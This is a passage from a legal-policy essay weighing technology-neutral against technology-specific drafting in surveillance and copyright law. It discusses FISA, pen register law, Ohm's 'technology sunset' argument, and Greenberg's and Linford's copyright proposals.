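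Warner's committee unanimously approved a narrower definition, according to the news site The Record. But the House Intelligence Committee did not change the definition in its own bill, according to The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*. In December 2024 negotiators left Warner's proposal out of the annual defense bill, and Goitein testified in January 2026 that Congress had still not passed any improvement. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, although collection continues under a court certification from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

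Warner's version was narrow, but people outside the government could not have read the full opinions that determined its meaning. Goitein calls this "secret law." She still thinks Warner's version would be better than the 2024 definition, but she would prefer Congress to say openly that the new category covers only data centers for cloud computing. If the government later wanted help from another type of company, it would have to ask Congress again.

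This is an extreme case, because few laws involve a classified fact and most drafters who choose general words are not trying to keep a secret. But it shows that a general definition can help someone who wants to keep one, and that a narrow power can become very broad as a result.

### Rules for a single tool

Some people want Congress to write separate rules for particular surveillance tools. Izant's example is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a cell tower. Phones register with a nearby tower about every seven seconds, which lets the simulator collect identifying data from them. It has to collect data from every phone in range to find the one the police want, and it can locate that phone to within two meters. By Izant's count, 50 state and local police forces and 13 federal agencies had used the devices in the previous decade.

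Existing laws fit cell-site simulators badly. Pen register law covers some of the data they collect, but it was not written for a device that gathers data from everyone nearby. In 2012 a federal court in Texas rejected an application to use a simulator under that law. In 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its agents to get a warrant and delete other people's data, but the policy did not bind state or local police. Izant wanted Congress to replace this patchwork with a law that named the technology, required a warrant and protected bystanders.

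Spyware, which can secretly monitor what someone does on a computer, raised a similar question in the mid-2000s. Surveillance statutes do not cover many forms of it, though some people argued that Congress did not need a new law because these statutes already bar the unauthorized interception of electronic communications. Efforts to use the statutes as general privacy laws have also led to confused court decisions. When a lawsuit fails on what looks like a technicality, people may not notice that the law was never designed for the problem. Congress then has less reason to consider either a law on spyware or a broader privacy law.

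A statute on cell-site simulators would make police powers much clearer than the word "signaling" does. But it would not apply to a device that tracked phones in another way, which would be covered only if there were also a more general rule.

### Neutral rules that protect privacy

Orin Kerr, whose argument for judicial caution appears above, defended the 2001 changes to surveillance law against some of their critics. He wrote to a technology mailing list that the wiretap and pen register laws "are not pure grants of government power" (Kerr 2002). They also restrict the government. The Wiretap Act prohibits interception and then sets out when the police may intercept, and pen register law requires the police to get a court order.

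If pen register law had continued to cover only telephones, the police might have been able to collect internet addressing data without any court order. The Supreme Court had already decided that the Constitution did not protect dialed numbers, and a court might have said the same about internet addresses. On this view, the 2001 act may have extended a weak protection to data that otherwise had none.

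Something similar had happened with an older law, the Wiretap Act, which until 1986 protected only transmissions that contained a human voice. In the first federal computer crime case, a hacker objected to investigators monitoring him on the network he had broken into. An appeals court ruled against him, partly because his data did not include a voice. Email was unprotected for the same reason, and Congress responded with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA).

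However, this defense doesn't work for cable records. They already had stronger protection, so leaving the old law alone would have been better for cable customers' privacy.

In *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* (2014), Kerr later proposed a much more neutral law. He explains that Congress wrote ECPA when storing data was expensive, so it treated live wiretapping as the main threat to privacy and gave stored messages less protection. Storage is now so cheap that companies keep almost everything, and a search of old messages can reveal more than a wiretap. Kerr would abolish the distinction between live and stored communications, along with ECPA's different rules for different types of provider. The police would have to meet the same standard to obtain the contents of any communication, whether a company had stored it as an email, a cloud document or a search request.

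He would also limit how much traffic data the police could collect with one order. His suggested unit is the "customer-hour," or one hour of one customer's records. If the limit were 500 customer-hours, the police could get about three weeks of records on one person or one hour of records on 500 people. This would work for any service that keeps records by time, including services that don't exist yet.

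In *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, Cooper (2026), a former federal prosecutor of computer crimes, proposes smaller changes with a similar aim. He says privacy law needs technology-neutral rules, and each of his four reforms would add a protection.

Cooper's most relevant proposal would raise the standard for pen registers, which collect data about communications live, to match the one for stored records. The police currently need to give a court "specific and articulable facts" to get stored records about someone's communications, but they can collect comparable data live by showing only that it is relevant.

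Cooper would also give emails the same protection as telephone calls under the Wiretap Act. The police could intercept emails only when investigating certain crimes, and defendants could ask a court to exclude evidence from an illegal interception. His other reforms would let defendants exclude stored messages that the police had obtained illegally and give companies an explicit right to challenge orders for their customers' data. He argues that none of this would undermine legitimate investigations.

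### Neutral wording and leveling down

Kerr points out that a legislature replacing two standards with one can choose the higher, the lower or something in between. The PATRIOT Act lowered privacy protection for cable customers by giving them the weaker telephone standard, while Cooper's pen register proposal would raise protection. Both can reasonably be called neutral, so the loss of privacy in 2001 came from the standard Congress chose rather than from its decision to have only one.

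A dispute over Google's Street View shows how people can mistake a policy choice for a requirement of neutrality. Google's cars recorded data from unencrypted wireless networks while photographing streets, and in 2013 an appeals court allowed a lawsuit under the Wiretap Act to proceed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected in *If the Courts Do Not Recognize Technology Neutrality in the Wiretap Act* that a wireless card is a radio receiver like any other. Since people may legally listen to unscrambled CB radio, ITIF concluded that unencrypted wireless data should have no protection either. But someone could accept the comparison and conclude that both deserve protection, so neutrality alone doesn't support either conclusion.

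Neutral drafting still contributed to the problem. Officials who want more access to data can describe a lower standard as a technical update, and legislators who don't know the technology may believe them. In surveillance law, the government that will use the new power often requests the update. Neutral updates can also protect privacy, as when Congress extended protection to email in 1986. But the changes of 2001, 2008 and 2024 all gave the government easier access to data or more companies to collect it from, while Kerr's and Cooper's plans remain proposals.

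A higher standard would also leave part of Escudero-Pascual and Hosein's objection unanswered. Under Cooper's proposal, the police would need the same evidence to record the phone numbers someone dials as the internet addresses they contact. Kerr's limit has a similar weakness, because an hour of wireless location records can reveal much more than an hour of telephone records. He acknowledges that some traffic data is more sensitive than the rest and that his measure is imperfect.

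The British distinction between a website and a particular page deals with this difference more directly, because it gives stronger protection to the more revealing information. But the distinction depends on how web addresses work, and Parliament would have to revise it if those addresses began to reveal different information.

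## The argument for specific rules that do not last

If web addresses change, Parliament will have to revise the British distinction between a website and its pages. Paul Ohm's argument would make this an advantage, though people who favor neutral wording see it as a defect. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (*Texas Law Review*, 2010), Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that Congress should usually name the technology when it writes a surveillance law. Officials then have to return to Congress and explain what they want when people switch to a new technology.

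Ohm wants legislators to treat drafting style as a choice, and he warns that a general principle in favor of specific wording would be as bad as one in favor of neutrality.

### The advantages of neutrality that Ohm concedes

Supporters of neutrality rarely explain their reasons in detail, so Ohm tries to make the best case for them, beginning with consistency. Before Congress loosened FISA in 2007 and 2008, the National Security Agency (NSA) faced almost no legal hurdles to monitoring a foreigner abroad whose calls traveled by satellite, but significant ones if the calls traveled by fiber-optic cable. It is hard to see why a terrorist should benefit from a telephone company's choice of route.

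He also accepts that specific laws tend to become underinclusive, because technology changes faster than Congress can act, and that legislators may not understand the technology. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told senators in 2006 that nobody should have expected the Congress of 1978 to predict the future of telecommunications, or should expect it of them.

Ohm finds these arguments persuasive on the surface but thinks each has a good answer, at least in surveillance law. On consistency, he says Congress should treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently, and that a separate principle of neutrality adds nothing to this. For example, US border agents may search travelers' belongings without suspicion, and the legal scholar Nathan Sales invoked neutrality to argue that the same rule should cover laptops and pads of paper. Sales also compared how much each kind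 of search reveals. In Ohm's view, that comparison should have been the whole analysis, and adding a presumption of neutrality counts the similarity twice.

The neutrality principle may also make legislators less careful about facts. Officials who wanted to change FISA told Congress that almost all transoceanic calls went by satellite in 1978, and that the law's stricter rules for cables had since come to cover calls its drafters meant to leave out. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, called this exaggerated because undersea cables also carried many calls at the time. If he was right, Congress may have had good reasons to treat cables differently. Ohm could not confirm either version, but he suspects that Congress did not investigate properly because it had already accepted neutrality as the goal.

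A neutral law often keeps up with new technology by covering too much. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telecommunications companies to design their systems so that the government can carry out lawful wiretaps. Congress was worried about digital telephone switches, and almost all the hearings and committee reports were about them, but it wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband and many internet telephone services. Libraries and universities objected that they might have to build surveillance access into their networks, but a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision. Ohm complains that a law that expands this way is no longer tied to the evidence Congress considered.

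On expertise, he answers that a neutral surveillance law usually gives the decision to the executive branch, which wants the information and works largely in secret, and rarely to a better-informed and impartial body. He cites the wiretapping abuses of J. Edgar Hoover's FBI and the NSA's warrantless surveillance after September 11, 2001. CALEA fits this description less well because an independent commission extended the law, though at the Justice Department's request.

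### Why a bad statute does more lasting harm than a bad ruling

Ohm relies on the Fourth Amendment to protect people when a specific statute stops applying, even though the amendment is very general. He therefore has to explain why he trusts courts, but not Congress, with general wording.

His explanation is that judges decide one case at a time. A judge who misunderstands a technology directly affects only the parties to that case. Later judges see how the ruling works on new facts, and police and defendants have a reason to point out its flaws. If Congress makes the same mistake, the rule applies broadly from the start. Legislators then turn to other matters and may not notice the damage, and they need another majority to repair it.

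This describes most rulings well, but it fits the Supreme Court less well. The Court's 1928 decision that wiretapping was not a search stood for 39 years and applied across the country. Courts also get few chances to correct mistakes about secret surveillance because, as Kerr observes in another article in the same journal issue, national security investigations rarely come before them.

If legislators find their mistakes hard to undo, they have a reason to write laws that apply for a shorter time. Crootof and Ard similarly conclude that laws written with too little information may do more harm than good if they last.

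### Why a change in technology may be better than a date

Ohm calls the de facto sunset described at the beginning a "technology sunset". A law that covers only telephones has no expiry date, but it matters less as people move to the internet.

An express sunset clause forces legislators to guess how fast the facts will change. If the date is too late, the law continues long after they would have wanted to reopen the debate. If it is too early, they must spend time renewing a law that still works. Ohm thinks a well-written specific law avoids this problem because it lapses when the technology has changed enough to justify another look.

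Ohm's example is the pen register law of 1986. With a four-year sunset, Congress would have had to renew the law in 1990, when there was almost nothing new to discuss. With a ten-year sunset, the first review would have come in 1996, when the internet was still too new, and the second only in 2006. Instead, the law kept working as people moved from landlines to cordless and mobile phones, and stopped fitting when they went online. Between 1997 and 2000, the share of American households with internet access rose from 18% to 41.5%. Congress rewrote the law in 2001, which Ohm considers close to the ideal time.

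The example is weaker than it looks. The Justice Department had sought these changes for several years, and Congress had refused, partly because privacy advocates resisted. The September 11 attacks ended the deadlock, so the good timing was at least partly accidental. Congress also replaced the old wording with the neutral definition that Ohm criticizes, which makes a second de facto sunset much less likely.

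A de facto sunset also depends on how narrowly a law describes the technology. In 2000 the press reported that the FBI had a tool called Carnivore for filtering and recording internet traffic. Two years later, Congress required the attorney general to report on the use of "the DCS 1000 program," Carnivore's new name, and any later version. Ohm considers this description far too narrow. He suggests starting with the product that caused the concern and describing it one or two steps more generally, in this case as a "packet-capture device." He would also regulate "keystroke logging software" rather than the FBI's particular program or all spyware.

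### What legislators can learn from temporary laws

Ohm borrows much of his account of fixed dates from Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Temporary laws are much older than the surveillance debates. The US Constitution limits funding for the army to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force Congress to reconsider whether the country needed a standing army and give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public.

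Gersen describes a temporary law as a decision made in stages. Legislators choose a policy now and choose again later, when they know at least as much as they do now. The second choice is most valuable when the first is likely to be wrong. If the first is probably right, an expiry date mainly gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

People often overestimate a newly discovered risk, and Gersen argues that a temporary law lets legislators respond without committing themselves to a policy they may regret once the alarm fades. It also makes lobbyists return for votes, and legislators may be less helpful to a company that misled them the first time. He compares this to venture capital, where investors provide money in stages and can abandon a project between stages.

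Gersen finds that passing a temporary law and then renewing it doesn't necessarily take more political effort than passing a permanent one, because supporters of a permanent law also have to defend it against repeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent law takes 10 units of effort to pass, while a three-year version takes 7 units to pass and another 7 to renew. The temporary law takes 4 more units, but its opponents may wait for it to expire, while opponents of the permanent law have to seek its repeal. If defending the permanent law takes more than 4 units, the temporary law takes less effort in total. Nobody can measure this effort precisely, so Gersen concludes only that neither kind of law clearly takes less overall.

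Gersen acknowledges several limits to the learning argument. Legislators may examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary, and their successors may ignore the evidence it produces. Businesses may also behave differently under a law they expect to end soon, which would make it a poor test of a permanent one. Kysar (2011) goes further and denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

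In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, Ranchordás (2015) argues that governments should collect the evidence deliberately. She recommends experimental regulations, which test a rule on a small scale for a limited time, perhaps in one area, and end with an evaluation. Several US regulators adopted temporary rules for ride-sharing companies such as Uber and Lyft. For other cases she suggests a "sunrise clause," which delays a rule until a certain date has passed and certain conditions are met. Her summary of this work, *The Innovation State* (2015), recommends sunset clauses for disruptive innovations because such innovations can quickly make a law obsolete. It also says regulators should favor innovation when they are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure about risks to health or safety.

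A de facto sunset includes no such evaluation. When people stop using telephones, no official has to find out whether the telephone law worked. But an express sunset ends a law for everyone, including people who still use the old technology, while a de facto sunset leaves their protection in place.

### What follows a lapse

Ohm acknowledges that a lapse would be dangerous if it left the police free to do anything, or prevented them from doing anything. He thinks "background rules", most importantly the Fourth Amendment, make both outcomes unlikely. Scholars often complain that the Supreme Court's Fourth Amendment decisions are unclear, but Ohm thinks this helps, because a government lawyer who can't predict how a court will rule on a new surveillance method will hesitate to approve it without limits, but doesn't have to reject it.

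The other background rule is the caution of private companies. The government usually needs a company's help to monitor modern communications, and companies worry that their customers will sue. After September 11, the telephone company Qwest refused to give the NSA customer records without a warrant. According to press reports that Ohm cites, three larger companies handed over their records. This protection may therefore be weakest when the government is most determined.

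These rules may balance out on average, but in any particular case the fallback position can be strict or permissive. It is strict if the conduct is forbidden, or requires a warrant, when the statute does not apply. It is permissive if the conduct is then allowed. The effect of a lapse also depends on whether the statute granted a power or imposed a restraint. Of the four possible combinations, only one clearly gives citizens more protection from the government:

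| | Strict fallback | Permissive fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Law that grants a power** | Officials lose the power until the legislature acts, so citizens gain protection | Officials keep the power and escape the statute's conditions |
| **Law that imposes a restraint** | Another rule still restrains officials, though perhaps in less detail | Nothing restrains officials until the legislature acts |

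Ohm's argument works best for a law that grants a power with a strict fallback. If CALEA had covered only telephone networks, the government could not have used it to make broadband companies redesign their systems. The FBI would have had to ask Congress for a new law, and the companies, libraries and universities could have argued against it in public. But while Congress was deciding, investigators might have lost evidence they had good reason to collect.

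When a statute lapses, the police may keep the power it regulated without the limits it imposed. Pen register law is an example. The Constitution does not protect dialed numbers, so if the statute stopped applying, the police might be able to collect them without a court order. This is why Kerr could defend the 2001 amendment as a protection for privacy.

When a specific restraint becomes outdated, people lose little if the general law they fall back on is also strict. Suppose a statute forbids the police to point heat-sensing cameras at homes without a warrant, and the police switch to another type of sensor that reveals the same things. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that using a thermal imager on a home without a warrant is an unreasonable search, and a court would probably rule the same way on the new sensor. People would lose only the statute's additional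 details, such as a requirement to delete the images.

When a law restrains conduct only on certain technologies, the same conduct may remain legal on new ones. The Wiretap Act, for example, originally covered only the human voice, so it did not restrict the interception of email until Congress amended it in 1986.

The same analysis suggests that Ohm's argument will be hard to apply to laws that regulate businesses. A company may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so when a specific restriction lapses, its customers may be left with only general protections such as negligence law. Surveillance is unusual because the government often needs legal authority before it can act, or at least before it can force anyone to help.

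The fallback also affects how soon legislators return to the subject. Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) argues that the renewal of a temporary law depends less on the law itself than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply. De facto sunsets probably work similarly. An agency will press Congress for a new law if it has lost a power it wants, but it has good reason to stay quiet if it has escaped a restraint. The people it is monitoring may not know that anything has changed.

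People sometimes move toward the technology that a law names rather than away from it, which widens the law's reach. By the government's account, international calls had moved from satellites to cables since 1978, so FISA's stricter rule for cables covered far more of the NSA's work than Congress had intended.

### How reliable the constitutional fallback is

The Fourth Amendment will probably continue to cover some new surveillance methods. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) predicts that most if not all judges would agree that the Constitution should recognize some searches in which new technology replaces physical intrusion. Judges disagree about which ones.

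For example, The Bulwark's *Can the Fourth Amendment Survive Digital Surveillance?* describes a drug case in which a woman and her daughter tried to exclude evidence from a camera on a pole. Three federal appeals judges thought the surveillance was an unreasonable search, but the women still lost. Such uncertainty may make a cautious government lawyer hesitate, as Ohm hopes, but it can just as easily encourage a bolder one to go ahead.

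The fallback may also weaken over time. Courts ask whether surveillance violates a "reasonable expectation of privacy," and *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that people expect less privacy as they get used to being watched. This is a particular problem for de facto sunsets, because a statute about an old technology lapses only after many people have adopted a new one. By then, they may already be used to the surveillance that comes with it.

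Countries have different default rules for methods that a statute doesn't cover. Freiwald and Métille found that Swiss law restricts several investigative methods that American law leaves to police discretion. The same gap could therefore leave people protected in one country but not in another.

### Evasion, gaps and disputed lapses

Ohm mostly describes people changing technologies for reasons unrelated to the law. But some people will switch technologies, or redesign a product, because the law does not mention the alternative. Crootof and Ard expect specific laws to encourage such "avoision," or getting around a law's purpose while staying within its wording.

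The FBI raised this concern about surveillance when it welcomed the court decision on CALEA. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Move to extend wiretap law to VOIP criticized* (2006), it said terrorists, spies and criminals would find it harder to avoid wiretaps by moving to new internet services. Kerr has made a similar argument for the rule that the Constitution does not protect information people share with a company. According to the Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*, he values the rule partly because it is technologically neutral and so stops criminals from using new technology to upset the balance between privacy and security.

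Officials can evade specific laws too. The FBI could have avoided the 2002 reporting requirement by using another company's software instead of DCS-1000. Describing a technology slightly more generally, as Ohm advises, would prevent the simplest evasions, but not evasion through a more thorough redesign.

Evasion also undermines his claim about timing. A specific law is supposed to lapse when important facts have changed, but someone who designs around it can make it lapse when they haven't. A specific law can also persist after important facts have changed. Crootof and Ard note that some laws still require elevators to have or accommodate human operators, which made sense when elevators needed manual control. These rules have outlived their purpose because people still use elevators, and they will probably remain until a legislature repeals them.

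The gap between a law's lapse and its replacement is a further problem. Ohm admits that the background rules are only a temporary substitute and that Congress should eventually replace laws that lapse. If legislatures take a long time to do so, the delay can affect what they pass, because companies that grow while the law is unclear gain money, customers and influence. In 2013, California created a new category for companies like Uber and Lyft, with fewer obligations than its taxi laws imposed. The new rules were specific, but they followed intensive lobbying rather than the open reconsideration that Ohm has in mind.

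Finally, people may disagree about whether a law has lapsed. An express sunset has a date that anyone can look up, and *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* argues that such a timetable promotes legal certainty. With a de facto sunset, somebody has to decide whether the new technology is still the one the law covers.

Even Ohm's main example is open to dispute. He says the old pen register law surely did not cover the internet. But the law applied to numbers "dialed or otherwise transmitted on the telephone line," and many people in the 1990s connected to the internet over a telephone line. Their computers sent numerical addresses along it, so a prosecutor could have argued that the law applied. Yet Ohm treats mobile phones as covered, even though a mobile phone has no line of its own to which the police could attach a device.

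In surveillance cases, a government lawyer working in secret is often the first to interpret technology-neutral wording, and may be inclined to find that an old power still applies but an old restraint does not.

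## A middle course: specific categories with room for equivalents

People disputed whether the old pen register law covered dial-up internet because Congress had named the telephone line without saying how the law should treat similar technologies. A legislature could instead name the technologies it knows, extend the law to their close equivalents, and specify who will decide whether a new technology qualifies. Greenberg proposed this for US copyright law in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016).

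The Copyright Act of 1976 gives owners exclusive rights to copy, adapt and distribute their works, and to perform or display them in public, whatever technology people use. Greenberg finds that, despite this neutral wording, Congress has revised copyright law many times and courts have treated equivalent technologies inconsistently. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, agrees with most of Greenberg's criticism but not with his solution.

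### Four problems with neutral copyright law

Greenberg's four problems are prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense.

Legislators can't foresee new technologies, or whether applying copyright to them will help or hurt the law's aims. Neutral wording means they don't have to guess what people will invent, but it still commits Congress to treating new inventions like older ones. A new device may harm copyright owners less than the device it resembles, and benefit consumers more.

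Copyright owners can also misjudge a new technology. Linford notes that film studios opposed Sony's Betamax video recorder, then came to rely on prerecorded cassettes for a significant part of their income. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying, because people could also use the recorder lawfully, such as by recording a program to watch later. Congress had considered bills to legalize home recording but waited for the Court to decide.

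"Penumbra" is H.L.A. Hart's word for the doubtful cases at the edge of a term's meaning, such as whether a Segway counts as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park. Greenberg thinks the penumbra of a technology-neutral law grows as the law ages, because people keep inventing things that might fall under its general words, while legislators put off revising it on the assumption that it will adapt without their help.

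Aereo designed its television service to exploit such a doubt. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), when a subscriber chose a program, a server assigned them a dime-sized antenna, saved a separate copy of the broadcast in their own folder, and streamed it a few seconds behind the original. If two people watched the same program, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies.

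Copyright law restricts transmitting a performance "to the public," and Aereo argued that each of its transmissions reached only one person. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. In 1976, Congress had probably never considered that a business might send the same program to thousands of people one at a time.

The problem of perspective is that judges can compare what two technologies produce or how they work internally, and may reach opposite results depending on which they choose. In *Aereo*, Justice Breyer looked mainly at the output, asking why viewers would care whether their program came through one large antenna or a tiny one of their own. Justice Scalia looked at the design, in which the machinery did nothing until a subscriber picked a program, and concluded that Aereo was not performing anything. Linford thinks neither justice seemed to notice that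 they were using different methods.

Greenberg also cites Napster, Aimster and Grokster, three services that let people download music without paying for it. They gave users much the same result, but courts held them liable on different grounds, partly because their designs differed. Napster relied on a central server, for example, while Grokster's software let users exchange files directly. The Supreme Court held Grokster liable in 2005 because it had taken "active steps" to encourage infringement, such as marketing its software to Napster users.

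The file-sharing cases are weaker evidence against neutral wording than *Aereo* is, because the judges had hardly any wording to interpret. The Copyright Act does not specify when a company is liable for its users' infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), courts developed the standards from common law principles and analogies to patent law.

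The Supreme Court narrowed those standards in March 2026, when it reversed a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox. A company is now liable on this ground only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. The majority reasoned that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's acts, it ordinarily says so expressly. As in the broadband case, anyone who wants a broader rule will probably have to persuade Congress to write one.

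Greenberg's last problem, pretense, is that neutrality can favor established companies. If copyright automatically covers every new way of using a work, copyright owners can block a newcomer or charge it whatever they like, even if the newcomer's service does them little harm.

Rights holders do not always want neutrality, however. A 2012 post on the Duke University Libraries blog describes a lawsuit over digital course readings at Georgia State University in which the plaintiffs invoked neutrality to compare the readings to printed coursepacks. But when neutrality seemed likely to help Aereo, a former head of the Copyright Office argued on behalf of rights holders that new technologies should be presumed illegal until legislators had examined them.

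Linford accepts that neutrality favors some interests over others, but he doesn't consider it a pretense. Congress meant copyright to extend to new technologies and had the authority to make that choice. If owners had to petition for protection each time someone invented a new way to use their work, the law would favor the newcomers instead and be unfair to older companies that had paid for permission.

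### Neutral law and lobbying

Greenberg argues that when neutral wording fails, the affected industries ask Congress for specific provisions, and that these tend to be the worst kind. They are hard to understand and drafted so narrowly that they help only the groups that lobbied for them. They also give courts almost no guidance on the next invention.

One of his examples is the cable television license. In 1968 and 1974, the Supreme Court held that early cable systems did not "perform" the broadcasts they carried, because they were more like a viewer's antenna than a broadcaster. In 1976, Congress rejected both decisions by rewriting the definition of "perform" to cover cable systems. It also added a long, detailed section that lets them retransmit broadcasts for a fee set by the government.

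This arrangement is called a compulsory license, because the copyright owner gets paid but can't refuse. The license is available only to systems that fit the section's narrow definitions. A company could therefore be similar enough to a cable system to infringe copyright but still not qualify for the license.

The cable license is a good example of an awkward specific provision, but it does not show that neutral wording caused the lobbying. Congress passed the license and the neutral definitions in the same act, in response to rulings under an older law.

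Linford also sees a tension between Greenberg's claims that neutral wording makes Congress complacent and that industries often get Congress to amend the law. Both could be true if legislators neglect the general rules while granting favors to whoever asks. But then amending the law more often would not necessarily improve it, and a statute built from named categories might give lobbyists more changes to request.

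### How technological discrimination would work

Greenberg calls his solution "technological discrimination," meaning that the law should distinguish between technologies. He describes it as a mixture of neutrality and specificity. Congress would write the law for known technologies but define each category by what its devices do, so the law would still cover a better video recorder.

The owner of a work would have a single exclusive right to exploit it in "covered technologies," replacing the separate rights to copy it, perform it and so on. The proposed categories include devices for recording audiovisual works, such as video cassette recorders and cameras, and devices for communicating such works to the public, such as broadcast and cable systems. The right would also extend to any technology substantively equivalent to those in a category.

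An agency would decide whether a new technology was equivalent. If it was, the company behind it would need the copyright owner's permission, and Greenberg expects this to happen in many cases. If it was not, the company would usually pay for a compulsory license at a rate set by the agency, and the owner could not shut the service down.

In Aereo's case, the agency would have had to decide whether thousands of small antennas were equivalent to a cable system. If so, Aereo would have needed permission, much as it did after losing in court. If not, it could probably have stayed in business by paying the fee.

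Under the license, the developer of a technology that fits no category would usually have to pay rather than escape the law. This should reduce the incentive to redesign a product just to avoid the law.

But letting an agency fit each new technology into the scheme, or charge a fee for it, might also reduce the pressure on Congress to reconsider the categories. Ohm values specific laws because they create that pressure.

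Unlike many other critics of neutral drafting, Greenberg therefore does not object to delegation. He wants legislators to leave new cases to "courts and agencies," and one of his complaints about current copyright law is that no institution has the job of adapting it. He thinks an agency would be quicker than Congress, though he acknowledges that both can fall under an industry's influence.

His version would at least delegate openly, because Congress would say which body decides and what it should compare, rather than leaving judges to work out what "publicly" means. Since *Loper Bright*, Congress would need to grant the agency that power clearly.

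The Copyright Office's three-yearly review of exemptions for breaking digital locks gives some idea of the work involved. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* finds that the review takes countless hours of participants' and officials' time on an ever-growing collection of exemptions. Yet people filed only 12 lawsuits with a meaningful connection to the rule in question during the period covered by one set of exemptions. The exemptions may have prevented some disputes, so the small number of lawsuits does not prove that the effort was wasted. But the time spent on the review suggests that an agency with a much larger task, such as classifying every new use of copyrighted work, would have a heavy workload.

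### Linford's reply

Linford's main objection is that the proposal replaces one penumbra with "a plethora of penumbrae." Greenberg suggests that a rule against skateboards in the park is clearer than a rule against vehicles, but Linford asks whether the skateboard rule covers a Segway or the hoverboard from *Back to the Future*. A statute with a dozen categories would have doubtful cases at the edge of each, and someone would also have to decide how to treat a technology that partly fits two of them.

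The problem of perspective would also remain. A device can be equivalent to another in its design or in its output, and it is unclear which matters under Greenberg's test. Breyer and Scalia could have had the same disagreement about whether Aereo was equivalent to cable. In Linford's view, the proposal shifts the burden of answering such questions from the courts to Congress or the agency without making them easier.

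This seems right about the wording, but it understates the value of the compulsory license. A company that loses a case like Aereo's may have to close, while one that wins may owe nothing. A fee set between those extremes would make a mistaken classification less costly for both sides, even if classification remained just as difficult.

Linford likes the license for this reason, and thinks courts could provide one without waiting for Congress. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court decided that a court should not automatically order a patent infringer to stop. A year later, an appeals court held in a case against Toyota that a judge could let the infringer continue and pay a royalty. The two sides would first try to agree on the amount, and the judge would set it if they failed.

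Linford found no copyright case that followed this approach, although the Supreme Court had hinted several times that one could. Other scholars doubt that federal courts have the authority to impose such royalties, or that judges are good at setting prices. His version also requires a lawsuit, so a small company would have to risk losing in court before it learned what it owed.

Compulsory licenses can also become outdated. After music publishers and Spotify entered a dispute over the license for reproducing musical works, Levy, Mustico and colleagues (2025) discussed in *No Advance Permission Required* how far the original reasons for such licenses still hold. Whoever set the fee for a new technology would probably have to review it as the market changed.

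Politics may be a greater obstacle than any of these. Linford considered copyright reform "toxic" in Congress in 2016, after a public backlash against an earlier attempt to expand protection. He expected a long wait for anything like Greenberg's act.

### Local surveillance ordinances

Some American cities combine general and specific wording in a different way. *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* (Rebecca Williams, Belfer Center, 2021) reviews sixteen local laws on government surveillance. Many of these laws first define surveillance technology broadly, as any electronic device or software that can collect or analyze information about an identifiable person or group. They then list particular technologies to include or exclude.

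Under Greenberg's approach, the law would cover the named categories and their equivalents. These ordinances instead cover whatever meets a general definition, and their lists are meant to settle doubtful cases.

The lists have also caused problems. Many places exclude "cameras attached to government property," which could exempt a powerful streetlight camera from oversight. Some lists name a brand, such as the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, that may not be relevant in a few years. Broad definitions can also cover too much. San Francisco had to amend its definition of facial recognition technology after realizing that it included city employees' iPhones, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended up reporting on its use of TweetDeck, a tool for managing Twitter accounts.

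Williams suggests keeping a broad definition in the law and moving the names of prohibited tools, such as facial recognition, to a separate public document that officials can update. A city would then not have to amend its ordinance each time a company released a new product. Some AI laws similarly let officials update the amount of computing power that triggers their requirements. Williams also recommends outside audits to find tools that agencies have failed to disclose.

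The ordinances handle delegation better than Greenberg's proposal does, because everywhere except New York City an elected body reviews the technology. General wording brings a new tool before elected officials, who can then consider it individually. Birnhack's concern that neutral laws shift power to judges has less force when voters can remove the people who decide.

Overinclusion is also less harmful here than in copyright law, where it can force a business to close. If the definition covers TweetDeck, someone has to write an unnecessary report.

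However, elected officials can review only what agencies tell them about. Fifteen of the sixteen places require an annual report, but when Williams looked in April 2021, she could find reports for 2020 from only five. Some of the missing reports may have been late, but several of those she found contained little evidence. Seattle, for instance, relied only on a lack of complaints to judge whether a tool affected some groups unfairly.

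## The case against technology-specific laws

Ohm and Greenberg both assume that legislatures will write laws for new technologies, and argue about how to word them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks legislatures should usually leave new technologies to existing laws. Other critics accept that new laws are sometimes necessary but doubt that legislators can define a technology well enough, or that any choice of wording will keep a law up to date.

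### The case for doing less

American judges built much of the law on contracts, property and injuries case by case, without statutes. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that this body of law, called the common law, already covers most of the harm a new technology can do. Robbery is wrong whether the robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Dickinson thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general."

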